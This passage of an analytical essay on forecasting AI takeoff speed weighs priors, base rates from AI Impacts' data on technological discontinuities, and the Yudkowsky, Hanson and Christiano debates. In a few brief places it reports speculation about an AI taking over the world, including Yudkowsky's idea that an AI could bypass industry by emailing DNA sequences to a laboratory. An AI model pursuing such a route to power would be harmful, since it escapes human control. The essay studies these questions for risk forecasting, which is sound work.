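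The statistician Bruno de Finetti allowed such a lottery by dropping the requirement that the total probability of an infinite list of separate outcomes equal the sum of their individual probabilities. Every ticket can then have probability zero while the whole lottery has probability 1. This is consistent, but it doesn't help a forecaster, because any finite set of tickets also has probability zero. She would have to be certain that the jump exceeds any given number of years of trend, even a billion. Statisticians sometimes use a flat "improper" prior over an unlimited range because enough data about the quantity can turn it into a proper distribution, but nobody has data about a jump that hasn't happened.

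So she needs a cap, M. If the size of the jump is uniform between 0 and M years, the chance that it exceeds 100 years is 1 − 100/M. She might instead choose a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each factor of ten, so a jump of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100. With a minimum of one year, the chance of exceeding 100 is then 1 − 2/log₁₀ M.

| Cap M, in years of trend | Chance of more than 100 years, uniform | Chance of more than 100 years, log-uniform |
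|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 67% |

None of these percentages contains any information about AI. The log-uniform column looks more moderate, and it has a respectable defence. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that two problems in which we have the same knowledge should get the same probabilities. If we know so little about the size of a jump that measuring it in months instead of years should make no difference, his argument leads to the log-uniform shape. But the total of the log-uniform prior is also infinite, at both ends, so it needs a minimum as well as a cap. With M at 10,000, lowering the minimum from a year to a hundredth of a year cuts the chance of exceeding 100 from 50% to 33%. The average is even more sensitive. With the minimum at a year, raising the cap from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases the expected size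 from about 145 years to about 72,000.

A very high cap on the size of a jump increases the penalty for leaving that size as a free parameter. Under a uniform prior, the chance of a jump that rounds to ten years is 1 in 200 if the cap M is 200 and 1 in 10,000 if M is 10,000. If a ten-year jump occurred, the hypothesis with the higher cap would have given it one-fiftieth of the probability that the other did. *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* discusses the corresponding difficulty in physics, where critics say that nobody can call the constants of nature improbably well suited to life without a proper distribution over their possible values. It treats this as a difficulty for testing any theory with free parameters.

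### The same cap on another scale

Even if someone justifies a cap, indifference gives no unique answer, because the result depends on which description of the quantity one is indifferent about. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if one is indifferent over side length, 1/4 if over face area, and 1/8 if over volume.

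The problem is worse for AI. Suppose a machine now takes an hour to do a fixed task, its speed has been doubling every year, and a jump can be worth at most ten years of trend, which would make the machine 1,024 times faster. If a forecaster is indifferent over years of trend, the chance that the jump is worth more than five years, a gain of more than 32 times, is 50%. If she is indifferent over the speed after the jump, the chance is 97%, since most speeds between 1 and 1,024 times the current speed are more than 32 times it. If she is indifferent over the time the task then takes, which is another way to describe the same speed, the chance is 3%, since most times between 1/1,024 of an hour and one hour are longer than 1/32 of an hour.

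Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, gives the same kind of example with the wavelength and frequency of light, and draws a more radical conclusion than most. He keeps the part of the principle that says to treat alternatives alike when no reason favours any of them, but denies that the result must be a probability. In complete ignorance, he would give the same value, I, to every outcome that is neither logically necessary nor impossible. A jump of 50 to 100 years, a jump of over 100 years and a jump of over 50 years would all get I, whereas the probability of the third would have to be the sum of the probabilities of the first two.

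I think this is a fair description of complete ignorance, but a forecaster who stopped there couldn't weigh a precaution against the loss it might prevent. It is more practical to report a range. If she can't choose between caps of 1,000 and 1,000,000 years on a log-uniform prior, she should say that the chance of more than 100 years is between 33% and 67%, and that the range is this wide because she is unsure of the cap.

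### Records and margins

Past jumps in technology give some information about how large the next one might be. Suppose a forecaster knows the sizes of 99 earlier jumps, the largest equal to 50 years of progress on the previous trend, and regards the next jump as another case of the same kind. Before anyone looked, each of the 100 jumps was equally likely to be the largest. The next one therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking the record, and after n comparable cases the chance is 1/(n + 1). This holds without a cap on jump size and for a distribution of any shape, provided that there are no ties.

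It gives no information about the margin, however. If the record falls, the new one might be worth 51 years or 51,000. That depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very large cases become rarer than merely large ones. Many quantities with occasional enormous values, such as the sizes of cities, roughly follow a power law. Once a jump has exceeded some threshold x, the chance that it also exceeds a larger size y is then (x/y)^a, where a is the tail index. Adding the average overshoot, x/(a − 1), to the threshold gives

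expected size beyond x = a·x/(a − 1).

If the old record is 50 years, the expected size of a new record is 75 years when a is 3, 100 when a is 2, 150 when a is 1.5 and 550 when a is 1.1. When a is 1 or less, the expected size is infinite. In a thin-tailed distribution, a new record might exceed the old one by an average of ten years, however high the old one was, so the expected new record would be 60 years.

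Together, the record rule and the power law give a chance of 10^(−a)/(n + 1) that the next case beats the old record by a factor of ten or more. After 99 cases, that is 1 in 1,000 if a is 1 and 1 in 10,000 if a is 2. A long record therefore makes gigantic jumps improbable, but even a small chance of one may dominate a decision if the loss would be large enough.

Real jumps are finite, so a cap is needed again when a is 1 or less. The choice of cap matters less here than it did under indifference. With a at 1, raising the cap from 1,000 years to 1,000,000 increases the expected size of a new record from about 158 years to about 495, whereas the same change multiplied the log-uniform average by 500. The index is hard to estimate because only the few largest cases carry much information about the tail. An estimate of 1.5 from ten large cases has a standard error of about 0.5, so the data would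 be compatible with an index of either 1 or 2. Without a cap, the expected new record would be infinite with an index of 1 and 100 years with an index of 2.

All of this assumes that the arrival of general AI is comparable to the earlier cases.

### A bomb described in 1800

Bensinger argued in the 2021 conversations that such comparisons can be nearly worthless. He imagined an alien telling a forecaster in 1800 that totally new physics would one day allow a bomb powerful enough to level a city. The forecaster must then judge how likely the bomb is to do far more, such as igniting the atmosphere or destroying the Earth. Bensinger thought the history of boat and building sizes would barely help her. If the bomb works by a different mechanism from gunpowder, its power depends on the physics, and she can't narrow the range much without investigating that physics. He granted that the real bomb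 did not destroy the Earth, and that someone in 1800 might have found valid grounds to suspect it wouldn't, but he thought she could have had no more than a suspicion.

Shah would have started with the reference class anyway. If one technology in twenty had produced some sudden, outsized effect, he would give about a 5% chance to the bomb having a far larger effect than the one described. He would then raise the figure on learning that the bomb used entirely new physics, but he wouldn't discard the reference class altogether. Like his low estimate of the chance that a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home, the 5% was a starting point that one relevant detail could overturn.

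Whether a technology rests on new physics could change the estimate a lot, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose half of all technologies with outsized effects rest on new physics, but only one in fifty of the others do. The likelihood ratio is then 25, so learning that a technology rests on new physics raises Shah's odds from 1:19 (5%) to 25:19 (57%). Learning that it doesn't lowers the probability to 2.6%. Someone who sees a 20% chance that general AI has the equivalent feature would arrive at about 13%.

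Ngo defended the use of history on other grounds. Even if bombs and boats have no physics in common, past cases might show how often people make great leaps of insight and how they tend to misjudge new technologies. Bensinger replied that this would hardly help the forecaster in 1800. If one path to the bomb were easy and another required a great insight, the forecaster might infer from history that people would take the easy one, but couldn't infer the explosive yield of the bomb that either path would produce.

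In his reply, Bensinger was answering a different question from Shah. Shah's 5% is the chance of an exceptional effect, which can be estimated from how often exceptions have occurred. Bensinger was asking how large the effect would be, which can't be estimated from a count of past exceptions, just as the record rule can't be used to estimate a margin. When physicists on the American bomb project worried about igniting the atmosphere, they calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it released it. A forecaster in 1800 couldn't do that calculation but still needed an initial estimate, and Bensinger gave no number to use instead of 5%.

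By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed with much of what Bensinger said about the bomb. He thought the real dispute was whether general intelligence involves anything like "totally new physics". He guessed that it doesn't, and was particularly confident if general AI came soon. He compared human-level intelligence to the first bridge longer than ten metres, which nobody would expect to be special.

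Bensinger started from humans, who evolved in an environment without particle physics or biochemistry and turned out to be able to do both. He did not claim that minds run on mysterious physics, and he thought the better analogy was a bomb using processes like those in the Sun. He said that worrying about the base rate for all technologies would be like entering a bookshop and fearing that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. Shah replied that the Sun would be informative to a forecaster who already knew that it couldn't be an ordinary fire. Otherwise, the phrase "like the Sun" would mislead her by hinting at an unknown process, and he suspected that "like the human brain" misleads people thinking about AI in the same way.

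The dispute is therefore about the mechanism that would produce general AI, and evidence about that mechanism can settle it. Shah's low figure stands if general AI comes from extending known methods, with each extension giving about the expected gain. If general AI instead depends on a method that older systems lacked entirely, the record of past technology gives very little reason to rule out a large jump.

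### The antiprediction

Thirteen years earlier, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, Yudkowsky (2008) had tried to draw a startling conclusion from ignorance. He described a man who put his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or lose. The man should have treated each combination of balls, rather than winning and losing, as equally likely. He would then have predicted that he would lose, which sounds specific but requires hardly any information. Yudkowsky called such a statement an "antiprediction" because it sounds bold only when people pay too much attention to a tiny part of the range of possible answers.

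Yudkowsky applied this to the duration of takeoff. He argued that the durations humans find natural are not special on a logarithmic scale running from the Planck time, which is far shorter than any measured process, to the age of the universe. People find it hard to believe that an AI could pass from below human level to far above it in less than a week, but a week is 10⁴⁹ Planck times. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered the range between these a narrow target, so he thought a rapid self-improvement would probably take less than a week or more than a century. In the latter case, he added, a faster AI would overtake the slow one. He called this "a pretty naive version" of his argument.

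The table shows what happens to the conclusion when the range or the scale changes.

| Range of possible durations | Indifferent over | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to age of universe | logarithm of duration | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| One operation at 2 GHz to age of universe | logarithm of duration | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| One hour to 1,000 years | logarithm of duration | 32% | 54% | 14% |
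| One hour to 1,000 years | duration | 0.002% | 10% | 90% |
| One hour to 1,000 years | speed (1 divided by duration) | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0001% |

The row for the Planck time reproduces Yudkowsky's result. More than half of its range consists of durations too short for his processor to complete one operation, and nobody believes that an AI could transform itself that quickly. When the range covers only durations that someone might seriously propose, human timescales become the most likely. The opposite argument, that ignorance favours a slow takeoff because there are many more long durations than short ones, works only in the row that is indifferent over duration, and it reverses if the prior is indifferent over speed instead.

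Yudkowsky's remark about overtaking is a better argument because it concerns what would happen in the world. If each of five independent projects had a one-in-three chance of taking off in under a week, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87%. But projects that use the same chips and publish in the same journals aren't independent, and if they all share one speed, the chance stays at one in three. A slow project with a long head start might also finish first.

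Hanson (2008) replied the next day in *What Core Argument?*, saying that the talk of Planck intervals made him feel like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He estimated that an AI would have to increase its capability by over twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world within a week, which he said very few AI researchers or growth economists would expect. He agreed that evolution had probably left large improvements to be found in the design of minds, but said this did not show that anyone could find many of them quickly. In the comments, Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right except at the very end, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology. He expected that bringing an AI to the critical point would take some years of work.

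Hanson was right that the size of a space of possibilities does not determine how quickly someone will move through it. He proposed extrapolating from historical growth instead. This requires choosing historical cases, and he acknowledged that Yudkowsky wanted to include the origins of life and human minds.

Yudkowsky's broader case does not depend on the antiprediction. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining a fast takeoff as one lasting weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Yet in *What I Think, If Not Why*, written two days after the antiprediction, he said that his core argument did not need a one-week takeoff and that two years, or about 10¹⁷ operations, would be enough. On a logarithmic scale, 10¹⁷ is the midpoint of the range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ that he had dismissed as a narrow target.

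### Where a real bound could come from

A useful bound has to come from facts about computation or research. Physics provides some bounds that are certain but loose. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use many millions of times that much energy on a single arithmetic operation. One operation involves many bits, but the limit still leaves room for an enormous jump in efficiency.

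Counting operations gives a tighter limit on one measure, the compute needed to train a language model to a set level of performance. Suppose a model at that level now takes 10²⁷ operations to train. No method can use fewer than one operation, and getting from 10²⁷ to 1 takes about 90 halvings, or 60 years at the trend rate of one halving every eight months. A 100-year jump on this measure is therefore impossible, whatever prior one holds. Yudkowsky himself wrote that a well-designed mind would need far less data and computation than a human, but not zero. If training needs at least 10¹⁵ operations, about a week of computing on his 2 GHz processor, the largest possible jump falls to 27 years.

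Even with that cap, the probability of a large jump depends on the scale chosen for the prior. The chance that a jump exceeds ten years is 63% if its size is uniform between 0 and 27 years, and 30% if it is log-uniform between 1 and 27. These estimates differ by about a factor of two, but both rule out a 10,000-year jump. The cap also leaves open what new abilities a developer could gain by using the saved compute.

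The time experiments take limits speed in a similar way. If a fraction w of research time is spent waiting for experiments, such as training runs, and AI makes the rest s times faster, research as a whole becomes 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times faster. In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky estimated that correcting the visible flaws in human thinking would speed up the cognitive part of science by at least a factor of 1,000. If experiments take up 10% of the time and can't be sped up, making the rest 1,000 times faster makes research as a whole only 9.9 times faster.

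An audience member made much the same point at Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2011 debate, saying that however fast a machine thinks, it takes a long time to build a factory that can build tanks. Yudkowsky answered that an observer could once have raised the same objection about humans. Human brains have no access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, so the observer might have concluded that people could never make much. People built factories instead, far faster than evolution had built ribosomes. An AI might find a similar way around existing industry, perhaps by emailing a DNA sequence to a laboratory that returns the protein within 72 hours.

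The reply weakens any bound based on today's factories, but the 72 hours each experiment takes still sets a bound. A project that needs 100 such experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, takes at least 300 days. If a better designer needs only five, the project takes at least 15 days. We therefore need to estimate how many experiments must happen in sequence, a number that running thousands in parallel doesn't reduce.

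Measuring the returns to research could put a limit on how much progress one insight leads to. Suppose an insight doubles the efficiency of AI software, and each doubling enables AI researchers to find r further doublings. The total number of doublings is 1 + r + r² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. That is two doublings if r is 0.5, and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and any bound has to come from hardware or experiments.

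In 2011, Hanson cited Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, as evidence that returns run out. Eurisko improved for a while and then slowed down. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough, and Hanson agreed. Yudkowsky pointed out that Lenat had then spent many years building Cyc, a huge collection of hand-entered knowledge, and that it hadn't taken off either. These cases suggest low returns for those two programs, but neither gives a value of r for modern systems. A measurement of r would have to be precise, because an estimate of 0.9 plus or minus 0.1 is compatible with both a fivefold multiplier and no limit.

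## Taking a base rate from past technologies and human evolution

A forecaster who can't derive the chance of a jump from simplicity or from ignorance can count how often past technologies jumped. The most thorough count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. The same data give rates from 0 to over 60%, depending on what counts as a case, and people who accept all the data still disagree about whether they bear on AI. The one observed case of general intelligence, that of humans, seems to favour a different answer.

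### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. The suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on the group's website, and image searches for abrupt graphs. The researchers did not fully investigate about fifty of them. For the rest, they looked for measures that people might naturally care about and that had usable data. They avoided measures contrived to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street after her household found a cheap supplier.

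AI Impacts compared each new record with an extrapolation of the earlier ones, usually a straight line or an exponential. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". A researcher then called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend regular enough for the new point to be a clear departure from it. When data are sparse or noisy, a point can lie far from the best-fitting line without being very surprising.

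The collection covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contain at least one jump of ten years or more, for a total of 88 jumps. Of these, 39 are large, but only 14 of the large ones are robust. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can break several records at once.

| Event | Measure | Years of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
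| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest span | over 100 |
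| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | warmest working temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the largest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as effective as TNT by weight. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests several features that could explain the leap: newly discovered physics, a sharp rise in spending, late recognition that a bomb was possible, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy is about a single pile going quickly from inert to highly reactive, which is unrelated to how much better bombs became.

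Another major reason for the 7,000-year figure is that explosives had been improving slowly. The bomb was about 2,250 times as effective as the best earlier explosive, which is roughly 11 doublings. The compute that language models need for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so 11 halvings take about seven and a half years. An equally large leap in training efficiency would therefore fall below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and not be recorded as a jump. A 100-year jump on that measure is impossible, so the ten-year threshold is more useful for a fast-moving field. Of the 38 trends, 16 (42%) have a robust jump of at least ten years.

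AI Impacts warns that its collection is heavily skewed towards jumps, because the researchers went looking for them, and calls its rates something like an upper bound. Gaps in the record bias the rates downward, since some trends cover only a short period. Grace expected many small errors in the data, but would have been surprised if better data led to more than three additions or removals in the list of ten events.

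The size of a jump also depends on the trend line used to measure it. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the warships had no jumps. Fitting exponentials to self-accelerating AI progress would likewise exaggerate jumps or create false ones.

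### From a count to a probability

Twelve of the 38 trends contain a large, robust jump, so the chance of finding one in the recorded history of a similar trend is 32%, but that history may span centuries. AI Impacts puts the average at 0.1% per trend per year, so the chance over 20 years is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. For trends that have jumped at least once, the yearly rate is twice as high, and the 20-year chance is about 4%.

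A rate per unit of progress may better suit questions about a particular milestone, such as AI passing human level. On average, 14% of the progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps. A milestone placed at random within that progress would therefore have about a 14% chance of falling within a jump, even though jumps take up very little time.

| Cases | Kind of jump | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 38 trends | large and robust | 32% |
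| 21 areas | large and robust | 43% |
| 16 features of products | large | 69% |
| 8 technical features | large | 38% |
| 6 measures of product performance | large | 0% |
| 2 AI trends | ten years or more | 0% |
| One trend over 20 years | large and robust | 2% |
| One milestone in a trend | large and robust | 14% |

A "feature" is something desirable that isn't the main point of the activity, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure comes close to the main point, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Scores on tasks that customers pay for look more like performance measures, which would favour a low rate of large jumps for AI. None of the six performance measures had a large jump, but this is thin evidence. If the true rate were 39%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of finding no large jumps in six such measures. The two AI trends, chess ratings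 and errors in image recognition, are even weaker evidence.

Correcting for selection effects could lower all these figures. A comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post that lists technologies and whether each seemed to jump, compares the list with AI Impacts' findings. Eight entries overlapped, and the post had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had confirmed three. The comment adds that even this rate is probably too high for a single technology, because a category such as robotics contains many technologies and counts as a jump if any one of them jumped. If each of 20 technologies in a category had a 3% chance of jumping, the category would have a 46% chance of at least one jump.

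When AI Impacts had verified about five examples, it judged the default chance of any particular large jump to be quite low. After the longer search, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. A prior between 2% and 15% seems fair for a forecaster with no special knowledge of AI, and Shah's starting figure of 5% falls in that range.

Fifteen of the 38 trends also had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace had only glanced at this pattern and thought it needed checking. If it holds, a laboratory that sees one jump shouldn't assume that progress over the next year will return to its old rate.

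### Why crowded fields might jump less

In a 2021 discussion with colleagues, Christiano gave a reason for the base rate, which makes it easier to trust. He considers it a strong empirical fact that valuable improvements in technology usually take a lot of work. He is a little less confident that larger rewards draw more people into a field. As more people search an area, a small idea with a huge payoff becomes less likely to remain undiscovered. A team that is large compared with all previous efforts can still make a giant leap, and a small team might get lucky, though its chances fall as the field grows.

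AI Impacts' data fit this account fairly well. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. The shells were small and the gun was accurate enough only to hit a target the size of a city, but it was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. But she lists as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into improving them, and nobody on the project had measured effort.

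When Christiano looked up the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, he read its results as roughly a hundredfold saving in compute on one translation benchmark and a tenfold saving on another. He said the size of the gain surprised him and counted it as evidence against his view, but he maintained that such gains were shrinking as the field became more crowded.

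Yudkowsky's main objection was that investment in a broad field needn't reach the particular work that produces the breakthrough. In 2020, companies were spending billions on software, but that didn't mean several of them were working on any particular program. He also thought core research teams often gain little from growing beyond about 50 people. If so, a hundred times more money may fund many more projects without making the decisive one much larger.

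This objection shows why the mechanism is hard to apply. After a surprise, someone can always say that AI was crowded but the successful approach to AI wasn't. The crowded-field argument is useful for prediction only if the forecaster defines the field beforehand, and defines it by the result people want. Christiano does this when he assumes that investors will put large sums into every economically important use of AI, but past jump rates can't establish that assumption.

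### Four first versions

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over several technologies that seem to have arrived without weaker predecessors. Yudkowsky's examples included the Wright Flyer, the first nuclear reactor, Bitcoin and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. He thought AlphaFold 2 had shocked its field even after AlphaFold had already done so, and that it was good enough to start replacing other methods, which AlphaFold wasn't.

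Gradualists reply that a first version may be new without mattering much. In the conversation by Christiano and colleagues, Cotra said that Christiano expects things to happen first in poor, small-scale prototypes and to change the world only after a lot more investment. Commercial aircraft came decades after the Wright Flyer, and the first nuclear reactor, at Chicago in December 1942, ran at about half a watt. Christiano thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021, and he guessed that AlphaFold 2 had fairly little monetary value. He is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, but he thinks a good demonstration need not be worth that much. He still counted protein folding as a modest point against his view.

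The reply works for all four, but it implies less warning than it may seem to. The first atomic explosion came 31 months after that half-watt reactor. Aircraft improved steadily for 16 years after 1903 and still produced a jump of 351 years. Grace's explanation is that the Wright Flyer could already travel at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of an ocean liner, but could not fly nearly far enough to cross an ocean. Range and speed then improved together. When range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed, all the gains in speed entered the transatlantic record at once, and the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner.

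The two camps also disagree about which event in AI corresponds to the Wright brothers' first flight. Christiano, as Cotra described his view, thinks it has already happened, perhaps with AlexNet in 2012, and that AI is now going through the long improvement that follows. Yudkowsky thinks it is the arrival of general intelligence itself. Bensinger could accept that the first general AI would be weak if someone argued for it from how GPT-3 works, but not if they argued from the weakness of early steam engines.

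### What bridges have to do with minds

More broadly, Bensinger questioned whether bridge lengths are relevant to AI. He saw no reason to expect them to differ between a universe where researchers could reach an efficient algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning and one where no such algorithm exists. If they don't differ, measuring bridges can't help us determine which universe we live in. Yudkowsky compared the exercise to someone near the start of the human lineage using the heights at which various species fly to calculate whether a species would ever leave the atmosphere.

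Ngo thought bridges could be evidence of how tractable the world is. If a few easily grasped principles gave people enormous power, history should contain more world-changing inventions, and general AI should have a larger effect. He added that past technologies show how competitive innovation is. Shulman replied, as he had when arguing against a secret algorithm, that progress is not concentrated in a few enormous ideas.

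Their answers make history relevant only if AI shares the features that kept other technologies smooth. Let w be the probability that it does, b the base rate from history, and u the chance of a jump that one would estimate from the nature of intelligence alone. Then

chance of a jump = w·b + (1 − w)·u.

With b at 5% and u at 50%, the result is 14% if w is 0.8 and 41% if w is 0.2. Raising b from 2% to 32% adds 24 percentage points when w is 0.8, but only 6 when w is 0.2. The dispute over AI Impacts' sampling therefore matters to someone who shares Shulman's view of relevance, but someone who shares Bensinger's can ignore most of it.

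Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried about giving w a low value whenever a claim depended on unknown facts. If he gave a jump in AI more than a 5% chance on those grounds, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for countless start-ups that promise to transform their industries. Their plans also look plausible from the inside and depend on facts about a physical domain. He cited the investor Peter Thiel, who had done extremely well financially, but whose ambitious bets on physical technology had, as far as Karnofsky knew, fallen far short of their original visions.

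The objection has force because it tests a way of reasoning against many cases. Someone who gives 5% to each of 100 independent claims should expect about five to come true, and has only a 0.6% chance of seeing none. A long run of false claims should make her distrust whatever argument led her to the 5%. But Bensinger had already named a relevant difference. General intelligence has taken over the world once and no beverage ever has, so a coffee start-up that aims to take over the world deserves much less credence. Karnofsky agreed that there were good reasons to take seriously the possibility of AI taking over the world, but he doubted that they extended to a sudden jump from some obscure corner of the field.

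### One case of general intelligence

Yudkowsky's inference from that case starts from the fact that natural selection adds genes a few at a time, and each must be useful when it appears. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, so relatively few changes must account for the difference between them. Selection favoured brains that were good at chipping hand-axes and outwitting rivals, but those brains could also master metallurgy and nuclear physics, which no ancestor had needed. He concluded that a small change to a design of roughly chimpanzee ability can make it capable of a vast range of new tasks, and that AI developers could come across a similar change. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but less than 10% of our effect on the environment.

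Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, and that a process can improve steadily at what it selects for while other qualities change in sudden jumps. If general reasoning is valuable, AI developers will accept higher costs or lower speeds to get it early, so it should first appear in a weak form.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a forum post, finds this reply incomplete. Evolution moves in small steps, so if it produced a rapid rise in intelligence, there must be places in the space of possible minds where small changes make a large difference. A process that always looks for the direction of fastest improvement seems more likely to find those places than a less directed one. The post also doubts that developers can aim at intelligence directly, since they train on narrow proxies for it. A commenter answered that evolution may have begun to favour general intelligence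 only very late, in which case steady selection from then on would explain the rise without any such places. The post concludes that evolution is weak evidence for jumps, which seems about right, because nobody knows when selection for general intelligence began.

A different explanation is cultural. The investor Jaan Tallinn summarised it by saying that human brains merely crossed a threshold at which knowledge could accumulate, and that culture then built the spaceships. A simple model shows how a small difference between brains could have this effect. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction r of what it inherited. The stock levels off at 1/(1 − r), which is 2 units if half survives, 10 if 90% survives and 100 if 99% survives. If nothing is lost, it grows without limit. A modest improvement in teaching can therefore multiply what a species eventually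 knows by ten. But when 99% survives, the stock takes about 69 generations to reach half its final size, or some 1,700 years for humans.

On this account, AI already has much of what made humans exceptional, because it trains on accumulated human culture. That weakens the case for a second leap of the same kind but doesn't eliminate it, since AI systems can copy what they learn to one another with almost no loss. Tallinn thought the dispute might depend on whether AI would soon stop relying on human culture and work directly from physics, or would need that culture for at least a decade.

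Christiano also used the human case to argue for a slow start. He guessed that humans were clever enough to transform themselves over a few hundred thousand years, roughly the time evolution needed to improve their minds noticeably. If they had been slower, a cleverer successor would have transformed itself first, and if they had been faster, a less clever ancestor would already have done so. A new process of improvement should therefore overtake the old one when it is only slightly faster. If human researchers need about a year to double what AI can do, AI should overtake them when its own doubling time is also around a year, long before that time falls to ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. The argument also assumes that the new process speeds up through every intermediate rate, so it can't rule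 out a threshold at which the rate jumps.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, another forum post, argues that many of Yudkowsky's early arguments for an abrupt takeoff support a fast but continuous one equally well. Human evolution fits that reading, because the rise of humans was extremely fast compared with the rest of evolution, yet each generation differed only slightly from the one before.

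The human case can still raise the base rate, but by less if Christiano's explanation has a higher prior probability. If that prior is 25%, a starting probability of 5% for a jump can rise to about 17% at most. If it is 2%, the same starting probability can rise as high as 72%. The estimate therefore depends at least as much on the plausibility of Christiano's explanation as on all of AI Impacts' findings about technologies such as ships and bridges.

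### DeepMind's working assumption

Google DeepMind needed an answer for its 2025 safety plan before these disputes were settled. The plan assumes approximate continuity relative to the inputs to AI progress, based on the historical base rate, evidence from AI itself, and conceptual arguments. Combining these is sensible because each covers a weakness in another. The history of bridges and ships is weak evidence about neural networks, while AI benchmarks are directly relevant but come from systems below the capability level in dispute. Conceptual arguments can reach beyond that level, though reasonable people have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

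The base rate supports DeepMind's version of continuity better than it supports the claim that there will be no sudden jumps in calendar time. AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so a sudden increase in spending could produce one. The American atomic bomb project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement from nuclear weapons in explosive power per dollar. If researchers measured all 38 trends against the money and labour behind them, some of the jumps would probably shrink.

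According to the plan, all-or-nothing results can still take people by surprise. Transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile are both examples. An unpowered warhead can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at about 7,000 knots or more, many times the speed of any aircraft then able to make the crossing, so the first missile to cross was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace notes that someone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast this. A developer who wants similar warning has to track the component skills of a dangerous task, such as the success rate at each step, and estimate beforehand how good they must be for the whole task to succeed.

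## Stating what the gradual and jump hypotheses forbid and leave open

A base rate gives a forecaster a starting probability for a jump. To revise it as AI develops, she needs to know how probable each new event was under each hypothesis, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky wrote that down in a form she could use directly. In their conversations of September 2021, each man complained that he couldn't tell what the other's view prohibited. She can reconstruct a good deal of it by asking four questions about each hypothesis:

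1. What does it forbid, in the sense of giving it a probability near zero?
2. What does it merely permit, without making it more likely than a rival hypothesis would?
3. Which quantities are free parameters, which its holder can set afterwards to fit the facts?
4. What would its holder count as a bad sign, even though the hypothesis allows it?

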